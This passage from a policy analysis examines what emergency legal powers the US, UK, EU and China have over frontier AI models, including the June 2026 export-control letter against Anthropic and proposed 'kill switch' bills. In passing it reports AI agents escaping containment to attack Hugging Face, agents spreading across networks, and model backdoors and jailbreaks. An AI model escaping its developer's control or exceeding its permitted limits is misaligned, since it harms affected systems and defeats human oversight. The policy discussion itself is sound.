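Chatham House, a London think tank, favours red lines that governments agree before a crisis, with set protocols that start when someone crosses one. For example, a model's involvement in designing a biological weapon might automatically trigger threat reporting, even before a comprehensive treaty exists. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that decision makers decide in advance what risks they will accept and what powers they will use beyond that point. A supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act praised its sponsors for "confronting this before a crisis forces the question" in a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

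In November 2026, California published recommendations that included a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act that would create authority to stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that both standards are matters of judgement, so whoever holds the power will have to interpret them under pressure. It advises organisations to write down observable signals instead, such as a model acting outside its test environment. Fixed triggers also make it harder for a government to ignore an inconvenient warning or to single out a company it dislikes. The Next Web raised a related concern about the AI Kill Switch Act, noting that the Trump administration would decide when to use it.

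The argument for discretion is that nobody can list the right triggers in advance. A rule based on the tests used in 2025 might have missed Mythos Preview, and developers can keep a model's results just below any threshold they know about. A rigid rule could also force a shutdown after a faulty test, or while hospitals were relying on the model to find flaws in their systems. Even Gomez and colleagues, who favour automatic triggers for a few kinds of incident, accept that someone will have to keep revising the list.

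The invented figures suggest using automatic triggers for steps such as notifying an agency, sending testers or convening ministers, where a mistake does little harm and hesitation could waste weeks. Shutdowns need human judgement, because a mistaken one would be extremely expensive and no rule can anticipate who will depend on the model by then. Several of the proposals instead define in detail when a government may stop a model, but don't ensure that anyone examines a model whose abilities have suddenly improved.

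## What emergency powers does the United States have over AI?

Congress has never passed an emergency statute for AI, so officials who agreed that a model was an emergency would have to use a power written for another purpose to give its developer a lawful order. Healy's *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* cites a count of more than 130 powers that a president can use after declaring a national emergency, most of which need little more than a signature. Few of them are suited to dealing with a private company that has a dangerous model.

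### Powers that officials could borrow

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is probably the best tool for getting information. Officials administering it can demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. They could send a demand to one company within days. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime, although the maximum fine is only $10,000. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the act for its reporting rules, but no court ruled on whether a law about industrial supply can be used to require regular reports on a product's dangers.

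The act also lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and allocate goods and services for national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. A president could probably use it to make a data centre give government testers computing time immediately. Using it to ban a release would take a strained argument, because the power is meant to make companies supply things. The act might be more useful when developers are willing to cooperate, because competitors who carry out a voluntary agreement under it have a defence against antitrust claims. Several companies could perhaps delay their releases together this way. Most of the act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

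The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the law behind most US sanctions. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. On the same day, he can then block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest and demand records of those dealings. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so there is some precedent for barring foreign customers from a model. But the Berman Amendment forbids the president to use IEEPA against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. IEEPA also gives the president little power over an American company that serves only Americans or keeps its model in-house.

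Section 706 of the Communications Act lets a president close communications facilities or take control of them. The president can use this power over radio in a national emergency, but must first proclaim a war or a threat of war to use it over wire communications, which Congress added in 1942 and which probably include the internet. Lawyers would argue over whether a data centre running an AI model is a communications facility or a customer of one. An order could take effect within hours, but cutting the data centre's network links would not stop the model from running, and hospitals and banks that rent space there would lose their connections too. Section 706 also gives officials no right to see an AI model's test results.

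As a large customer, the government can also write testing and reporting terms into its contracts, stop buying, or exclude a supplier from defence work, as the Pentagon tried to do to Anthropic in early 2026. By late June the two sides were fighting separate cases in Washington and California, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. This pressure is quick and hurts a company that depends on federal business, but no procurement rule obliges a developer to withdraw a model from its other customers.

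### The export-control letter of June 2026

Horizon points out that neither Executive Order 14409 nor the national security memorandum that followed it mentioned export controls. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict a frontier model.

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model in any country. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, according to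 the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to tell one company, privately and without public consultation, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) says Commerce had fairly regularly sent these letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about specific buyers in China. According to *License to Model* (HSF Kramer, 2026), it had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

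Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter nevertheless covered people of every nationality, so British testers at AISI, who had helped probe Fable's safeguards before its launch, would presumably have needed a licence too.

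More basically, using a model over the internet may not count as an export, since the user receives only answers and the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The Harvard Law Review notes that giving a foreigner in the US the source code of ordinary software counts as an export, but giving them the finished program does not, even though a skilled engineer can work back from the program to the code. Anthropic could also have argued that Fable fell under an exemption for widely distributed software.

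Some arguments support Commerce's side. Foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training their own model on them, so access may give away part of the technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that some answers could be controlled "technology" if they help people build cyberweapons. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would need proof that Anthropic's filters did not work. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for acting quickly, with officials stopping the possible export first and settling the technical merits later.

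The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. He said it could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. The technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that rival models could also find. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders had little to check either account against.

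On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Three days later, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Commerce lifted all the restrictions after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic had chosen to negotiate rather than sue. Legion dropped its case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the court never ruled on whether Commerce had the authority it claimed.

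Anthropic shut down both models less than seven hours after the letter arrived, whereas Italy took ten days to act after ChatGPT's data leak. But Americans lost access only as a side effect, because Anthropic could not verify users' nationality. A developer that can do so could keep serving Americans after a similar letter. If a model were used only in-house, such a letter would lock out the developer's foreign researchers while their American colleagues kept using it. Rozenshtein warns that those locked out might include the people needed to fix the problem.

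Mayer Brown describes a more orderly way to use the same law. Once officials had identified the technical features that worried them, Commerce could publish a control listing those features, and every developer would know in advance what it covered.

### Information, delay and shutdown

In an emergency, officials are likely to want a developer to provide information about a model, delay its release, or shut down a system already running. The table shows how existing powers apply to each of these actions. Most entries are interpretations of the law that no court has tested on AI.

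| Power | Hand over information | Delay a release | Shut down a running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Fairly clear | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| IEEPA | Records of dealings with a foreign interest | Foreign customers only, disputed | Foreign customers only, disputed |
| Export controls | Licence applications and export records | Foreign users only, disputed | Foreign users only, disputed |
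| Section 706 | No | No | Untested, and needs a war or threat of war |
| Procurement | If the contract says so | Only if the company agrees | Only the government's own use |

The federal government has reasonably clear authority only to demand information. If the developer of the January 2027 research model refused to cooperate, officials could probably find out what the model did, but they would struggle to find a law that let them stop the company from using it.

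The government has a stronger case under export law if a developer plans to publish a model's weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit for that law. The letter would have to arrive before publication, though, and the developer might argue that publishing is protected speech.

Threats to use emergency powers can work even if the powers' legal basis is doubtful, and may have led OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. They are less effective against a company that has good lawyers and is willing to wait for a court ruling.

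### Powers that Congress and California are considering

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of CISA, order a developer to stop a model from answering, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their consent. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and logs, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

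The bill applies to systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. The secretary could also subpoena documents and testimony. The bill gives the government no power to hold back a model's release.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other breaches, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. The fine may not deter the largest developers. A hypothetical company earning $50 billion a year from one system takes in about $137 million a day, so it would lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. A separate clause that lets the attorney general go to court is a stronger threat to such a company.

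Orders would take effect before any appeal. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill requires a report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline for the report and no expiration date for the order.

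In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) describes the response as "graduated by design", with shutdown as a last resort. The bill is looser than that, because it requires an order to be proportionate to the incident but the secretary would not have to try a milder step first.

The FRONTIER Act, the main frontier AI bill in Congress, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It would go further by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The secretary would need to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. Of the bills with published text, only this one could clearly stop the January 2027 model, if officials could show that the risk was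 imminent.

In August, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, for new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A version updated in November would add an Office of AI Security and civil penalties connected with near-misses, according to the Bureau of AI. The House had passed neither bill by then. Both will lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

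The draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress is narrower, because officials would have to persuade a federal judge before they could block a model. This protects a company from a vindictive official far better than an appeal after the shutdown would. It also takes longer, depending on how quickly a judge can understand contested test results. In November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would apply earlier in a model's development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed letting the government block risky training and having developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would apply to internal research, which existing powers barely cover.

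California's recommendations of 18 November include a shutdown power and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The state's governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. A state law could conflict with federal law. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would override new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though it is unclear whether that would affect a state's shutdown power. The SAFE AI Act, as outlined, would let states adopt stronger protections.

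### Emergency powers without an emergency

Some lawyers think the greater danger is that governments will use such powers too readily. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of catastrophic AI may make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many US emergency powers have come to give the executive almost unlimited discretion, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

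*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein 2025) gives the example of Trump declaring a national emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall that Congress had repeatedly refused to fund. "I didn't need to do this," Trump said. "But I'd rather do it much faster." Unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low at the time.

A president who can switch off an AI model could use that power against a company he dislikes. The June letter gave people reason to worry about this. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when it arrived, the defence secretary celebrated the letter in public, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. But there is also evidence that the letter was not retaliation. Officials were acting on a specific complaint from one of Anthropic's partners, and they lifted the controls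 within three weeks.

Time limits are the most commonly proposed remedy. The Cato Institute wants new emergency declarations to expire after about 20 days unless Congress approves them, and the ARTICLE ONE Act would allow 30. Schmidt reports in *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* that the bill passed committees in both chambers in December 2024 with only one vote against, but that nobody had reintroduced it in the following Congress by the time of writing. Neither limit would have affected the export controls Commerce imposed in June, because they lasted only 18 days and relied on a standing statute that needs no declaration of emergency.

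Court review has a similar weakness, because a fast-moving government can finish using a power before a judge rules on it. Contributors to the Yale Journal on Regulation defend emergency measures in stable democracies where judges actively examine them and clear sunset clauses limit them. But Legion did not sue until the eleventh day, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Reports to Congress also arrive after the fact, although a report on one order may discourage officials from misusing the next.

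Lieu answers critics that a narrow power written in advance is safer than a broad one stretched to fit. He argues that in June "Washington had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument", with no defined threshold and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic, the target of that action, also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. Lieu makes a good case for a law, and it partly answers Frazier, because a power with a defined trigger, a named official and a way to challenge decisions in court is harder to abuse than a secret letter.

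A new power would replace the old ones only if Congress restricted them. The AI Kill Switch Act does not change export law, IEEPA or the Defense Production Act, so an official who could not show that a covered incident had occurred could still send a letter like Lutnick's. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only way to restrict an American company's model, with an expiry date on every order. However, officials could then no longer adapt older laws to a danger the drafters had not foreseen.

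## What powers and plans do the UK, the EU and China have?

Congress could pass a law that binds OpenAI and Anthropic, since both have their headquarters in the United States. Other governments may have to deal with a dangerous American model when its developer, its weights and most of its servers are outside their jurisdiction.

### Emergency regulations in the UK

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary laws before Parliament has voted on them. These emergency regulations can contain anything an Act of Parliament could, according to *The Amber Book* (2025), the government's guide to central crisis management. In principle, ministers could order a British data centre to switch off a model on the day they learned of a danger. The guide sets out the procedure:

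1. The department leading the response establishes that existing powers are not enough and that there is no time for ordinary legislation.
2. With its minister's agreement, it drafts the regulations, and the government's legislative drafters review them.
3. COBR, the government's crisis committee, agrees the wording.
4. The King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister does so if the Act allows it.
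5. Ministers put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them.
6. Approved regulations expire after 30 days, but ministers can renew them.

The regulations must be urgent, necessary and proportionate, and the guide calls them a last resort. Ministers did not use them even for COVID-19, relying instead on public health law and a new statute.

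The regulations would suit AI badly. The Act covers threats to the UK's security only if they come from war or terrorism, which excludes a model that escapes its developer's control by accident and a gang that uses one to extort money from hospitals. In those cases ministers would have to show a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, which is harder before anything has gone wrong. The regulations also expire too soon to deal with a leap in capability. Holding a model back for 90 days, the period in the first draft of President Trump's executive order, would take three sets of them.

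The largest problem is that a developer with neither staff nor servers in the UK could ignore the regulations. British officials could serve an order on Google DeepMind's managers because the company has its headquarters in London. Even where officials can enforce the regulations, the maximum prison sentence for breaking them is only three months.

### The powers that ministers lack

In a report on 25 September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that ministers lacked the legal powers needed to intervene in an AI crisis. It called the existing safeguards, which rest heavily on companies' voluntary commitments, "imperfect and fragile". *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, by Whittaker, summarises the report's proposals for an AI bill. The bill would let ministers in a crisis demand information from AI companies, give them orders and, where needed, limit access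 to their models. It would also require companies to report serious incidents. The think tank modelled its wider framework on the UK's biological security strategy and wanted leading AI companies to take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.

The power to obtain information would probably be the most useful, because British officials can do little with the other two powers until they know what a model does. AISI didn't need it to test Mythos Preview, since Anthropic gave it early access. Two months later, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models. If a British law had required Anthropic to give AISI access to them that week, the company could not have obeyed both governments. British legal powers would therefore help ministers if a company was reluctant to give access, but not if the US government was unwilling to allow it.

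### The "kill switch" amendment

The government had no AI bill that could include the think tank's proposals, so MPs tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed the amendment in spring 2026 with ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter regulation. Eleven MPs from several parties supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Sobel argued that a superintelligent AI outside human control might do as much damage as a nuclear attack, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

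The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) includes the text of the amendment. Ministers would have to write further regulations before they could order a data centre, or an AI system running in one, to shut down in a catastrophic emergency. Data centre operators would have to install equipment to carry out such an order, keep a secure line to the government and rehearse regularly. After a shutdown, ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation if officials had stepped in to enforce them. The rehearsals might be the most valuable part, since an operator that had never practised might take hours to find the right machines.

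The bill had its second reading in the House of Lords on 14 July. Over the summer, peers were unsure whether it covered AI models. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to find out whether its definition of a digital service included AI models, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). In early September, peers called for emergency powers that included a kill switch, Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

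On 4 September, UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. A week later, the Cabinet Office opposed a new last-resort shutdown power and said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Its main reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model was available elsewhere or someone built another there, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC.

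That is a good argument against suppressing a capability. If criminals abroad can use a model to find flaws in NHS software, switching it off in Britain leaves hospitals exposed and takes it away from their defenders. The argument is much weaker when the danger is a particular system running in a British data centre. If OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face from servers in Slough, turning those servers off would have stopped them, even if other systems kept running in Texas.

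Part 4 of the bill would already let ministers give directions to regulated organisations for national security purposes, and large data centres would become regulated organisations. This general wording might allow ministers to order a data centre to disconnect an AI system, but without the equipment and rehearsals that Sobel wanted.

### What the government did instead

On 12 October, ministers said they would explore strengthening the bill against loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also describes work by AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warns that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The statement commits ministers to examining how companies could report near misses, but gives no date for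 a finished plan.

The government tabled its own amendment a week later. It would help officials learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the amendment much more broadly. In Smith's reading, if an energy company relied on a model, the regulator could treat the model's developer as a "critical supplier" wherever it was based. Officials could then inspect the developer, test the model or require the developer to test it, and impose sanctions for refusal. This would give ministers most of the information power that the think tank wanted. Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine the amendment.

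The bill was still not law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even if the two Houses agreed quickly, the AI provisions would still need secondary legislation, so officials probably could not use them if a leap came in January 2027.

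A dedicated UK AI law looks further away. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Eight weeks later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

There is some weak evidence for his worry. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a comprehensive AI law and the UK does not, yet the difference is only four percentage points. The two markets also differ in other ways, such as languages and competition rules. Even so, the delayed or withheld releases could include the model that British defenders most needed.

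### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act sets out a sequence of powers but almost no timetable for using them.

| Power | What it allows | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and test results | The Commission sets a deadline in each request |
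| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint experts to do so, with access to its source code if needed | The Commission sets a deadline for access, after consulting member states' representatives |
| Require measures (Article 93) | Make the provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond first |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None, but the provider must see preliminary findings and have a chance to answer |

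The ten working days come from EU rules on product safety, which let officials act first and hear the company afterwards if the matter is urgent. The Commission could therefore restrict a model quickly in an emergency, though it would need evidence. To order a provider to reduce a systemic risk, it must first carry out an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern". A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by alerting the Commission to a specific risk.

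The EU can act before anyone is hurt, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable effects. This makes its powers better suited to a capability leap than most of the American proposals. The fines are also substantial. The hypothetical company that earns $50 billion a year could owe up to $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum daily fine in the AI Kill Switch Act.

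Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes some forward planning. They divide models into risk tiers by capability, and at least one tier must be beyond the reach of current models. They then estimate when they might build a model that passes the highest tier, so that authorities can prepare, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Honest estimates could give the Commission months of warning. But developers have been surprised by their own models before, and a forecast that is wrong by a year may be worse than none if officials plan around it.

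### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The containment failures of summer 2026 were an early test of the Commission's new enforcement powers, which took effect on 2 August. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. By mid-October the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. On 4 December, four months after the powers took effect, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

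The Commission took 12 weeks to ask its questions, even though these companies had publicly admitted to the events. That would have been too slow if officials had needed to know within days whether the agents could escape again. However, the Commission was using its powers for the first time, and an investigation into past conduct is less urgent than an emergency.

The companies may also be able to argue that the law doesn't apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. The argument is strongest for OpenAI's internal prototype, which the company never released. It is weaker for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI launched it on 9 July, around the time the first attempt to escape toward Hugging Face began.

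The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and that the agents were attacking real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside one. The better reply is probably that Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The companies could answer that the duty applies only once a model has reached the market.

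If the lawyers are right, the EU has strong powers over a model once people can buy it, but hardly any six weeks earlier, when only its developer is using it.

### China's emergency system

China has added AI to its existing emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, from prevention to rebuilding. Officials have used these phases for earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics. In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area needing "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early risk warning and emergency response systems for AI.

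Zhang and colleagues take the list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI. But inclusion on a list does not give officials a plan for dealing with a particular model, and they consider the country's preparedness mechanisms underdeveloped.

The nearest thing to a playbook comes from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. It issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, nine months after the first draft. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, which it takes from an existing cybersecurity standard, and grades them at four levels of severity. The categories include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. A company following the guide would work through the same four phases as the law:

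- In *prevention and preparedness*, it invests in emergency measures before anything happens.
- In *monitoring and early warning*, it watches what goes into and comes out of its model, automatically and in real time.
- In *response and rescue*, it acts quickly to deal with the incident.
- In *recovery and reconstruction*, it reviews how well it responded.

Because this guide deals with incidents, it can miss dangerous capabilities in a model used only inside the company, as the American agencies' guidance can. Monitoring a public service may reveal that users are generating attack code, but a new model that only the company's researchers use has no public traffic to monitor. Its first dangerous answer may look like a good test result.

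### What binds Chinese companies

The guide, TC260's broader safety framework and a 2025 national standard are all advisory. The framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and the standard covers 31 kinds of risk in generative AI services. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, voluntarily committed to testing their models before release.

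China's strongest relevant rule is its 2023 regulation on generative AI. Providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. Officials can therefore stop a release before it causes harm. But the assessment mainly covers content, discrimination and individual rights, so a model could pass it and still be very good at hacking. The Cybersecurity Law is also binding, and in October 2025 legislators added language to it on monitoring and assessing AI risk.

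Chinese institutions test for dangerous capabilities. In November 2025, a government-affiliated research institute reported on 15 models that write code and rated two as high risk, partly because of how often they helped non-experts produce complete attack code. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have proposed a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" that call for more safeguards as a model's abilities grow and "red lines" that can halt its development or release. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make a similar framework compulsory, requiring frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safety measures at set thresholds. These requirements would fill in the first two phases of the emergency system, where current rules address capability least.

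In China, the distinction between rules and advice may matter less in practice than in law, because a company that needs a regulator's approval for its next product has good reason to follow that regulator's guidance on its current one.

### Speed, reach and acting before harm

The table compares what each government could do under the law as of early December 2026. The emergency entries are interpretations of laws that nobody has yet used against a frontier model.

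| | UK | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest compulsory step | Emergency regulations, possibly the same day | Information request with a short deadline, or an urgent restriction if the evidence exists | Official order to a domestic company, possibly the same day |
| Reach over foreign developers | Their British staff, servers and customers | Any provider that places a model on the EU market | Can block their services in China |
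| Action before harm | If serious damage is about to happen | Yes, for a foreseeable systemic risk | Yes for public launches, unclear for internal use |

Of the three, the EU has the most influence over developers abroad because they want to sell to its customers. But barring a model from the European market would not stop someone in another country from using it to attack a European hospital. The threat of a fine could do more, since it might persuade the developer to fix the model everywhere, though it could also persuade the developer to stay out of Europe.

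The UK, the EU and China would have little power over the research model of January 2027, which a Californian company uses only internally. British emergency regulations could not reach it, and Chinese officials would have no service to block. The Commission might ask for information if the company already sold other models in Europe, but the company would probably cite the research exemption. All three governments would have to rely on the developer's goodwill, the US government or their own intelligence agencies.

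If the company were in Shanghai, Chinese officials could probably question its managers the same day and order them to stop. British and European officials could do no more than they could with the Californian one, and AISI would have no testing agreement with the company.

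## Who would assess the evidence, and who would decide?

Before a government uses a legal power over a model, someone has to find out what the model can do, and someone with authority has to choose a response. The US has many of the world's best AI experts, but most of them work outside government, and several officials could claim the right to decide. The UK has fewer experts and a more settled way of making decisions in a crisis.

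### The testers already in government

The UK keeps most of its AI testers in one organisation, AISI. In 2025 AISI's website listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress set aside far less in 2024, up to $10 million, for the institute that later became CAISI. These figures are old, and they overstate the difference between the two countries because the US can also call on the NSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have supercomputers, classified facilities and specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

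The NSA does not disclose the size of its AI Security Center's staff, and a 1959 law lets it keep the size of its whole workforce secret. According to Horizon, the center works with CAISI on evaluations and is helping to study how the most highly classified networks could safely run commercial models. NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 2026, told it to form partnerships with willing AI companies. NSA staff might join a company's red-team exercises, help vet its employees or advise on protecting its data centres. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that agencies had until October to set up such a partnership programme. Even if the programme never produces a formal warning, it could help in an emergency because NSA testers would already know the engineers they had to question.

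CISA would be responsible for much of the work of turning a test result into repairs at hospitals and utilities. By June 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of Executive Order 14409, had a few dozen people, and some of its AI specialists had just left.

### Which experts would a crisis need?

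*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how the US government could bring in outside experts within days or weeks, and concludes that it currently could not. The institute calls the government's existing AI teams small and overextended, whereas Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security.

The report outlines seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years and sorts the people who might help into eight categories. As an illustration, the table pairs five of the dangers the report describes with the categories that would probably matter first.

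| Danger | Experts probably needed first |
|---|---|
| A hostile group uses a frontier model to speed up cyberattacks | Adversarial defence, application security |
| A hostile group uses one to make a biological weapon | Model evaluation and red-teaming, working with biologists |
| Someone remotely triggers a hidden backdoor in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure | Data integrity and forensics, engineering and hardware |
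| An AI agent escapes its limits and spreads across networks | Multi-agent safety, adversarial defence |
| A military AI system misclassifies what it detects and sets off an escalation | Systems safety and risk governance |

The eighth category, foundational research and safety engineering, would matter most for the January 2027 research model. Officials would need someone who could judge from the company's experiments whether the model was doing its engineers' work many times faster or only doing the easy parts. Few people outside the frontier companies have seen AI research automated at that scale, so the government would probably have to ask a competitor's staff.

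The institute gives several reasons for borrowing such people instead of employing them. Hiring hundreds of specialists at private-sector salaries would cost too much, and federal pay ceilings would probably prevent it anyway. Specialists' knowledge also goes out of date quickly once they leave the frontier. And the government was cutting its workforce when the report appeared.

These are good arguments against a permanent staff of hundreds, but a government still needs a permanent core. Outsiders arriving on the first day of a crisis need someone to brief them, give them a secure computer and tell them which questions the minister or cabinet secretary wants answered. Without permanent staff to do this, the government would spend the first week getting the outsiders set up.

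### How long hiring takes

The institute identified three federal hiring routes as the most promising.

| Route | Advantage | Limit |
|---|---|---|
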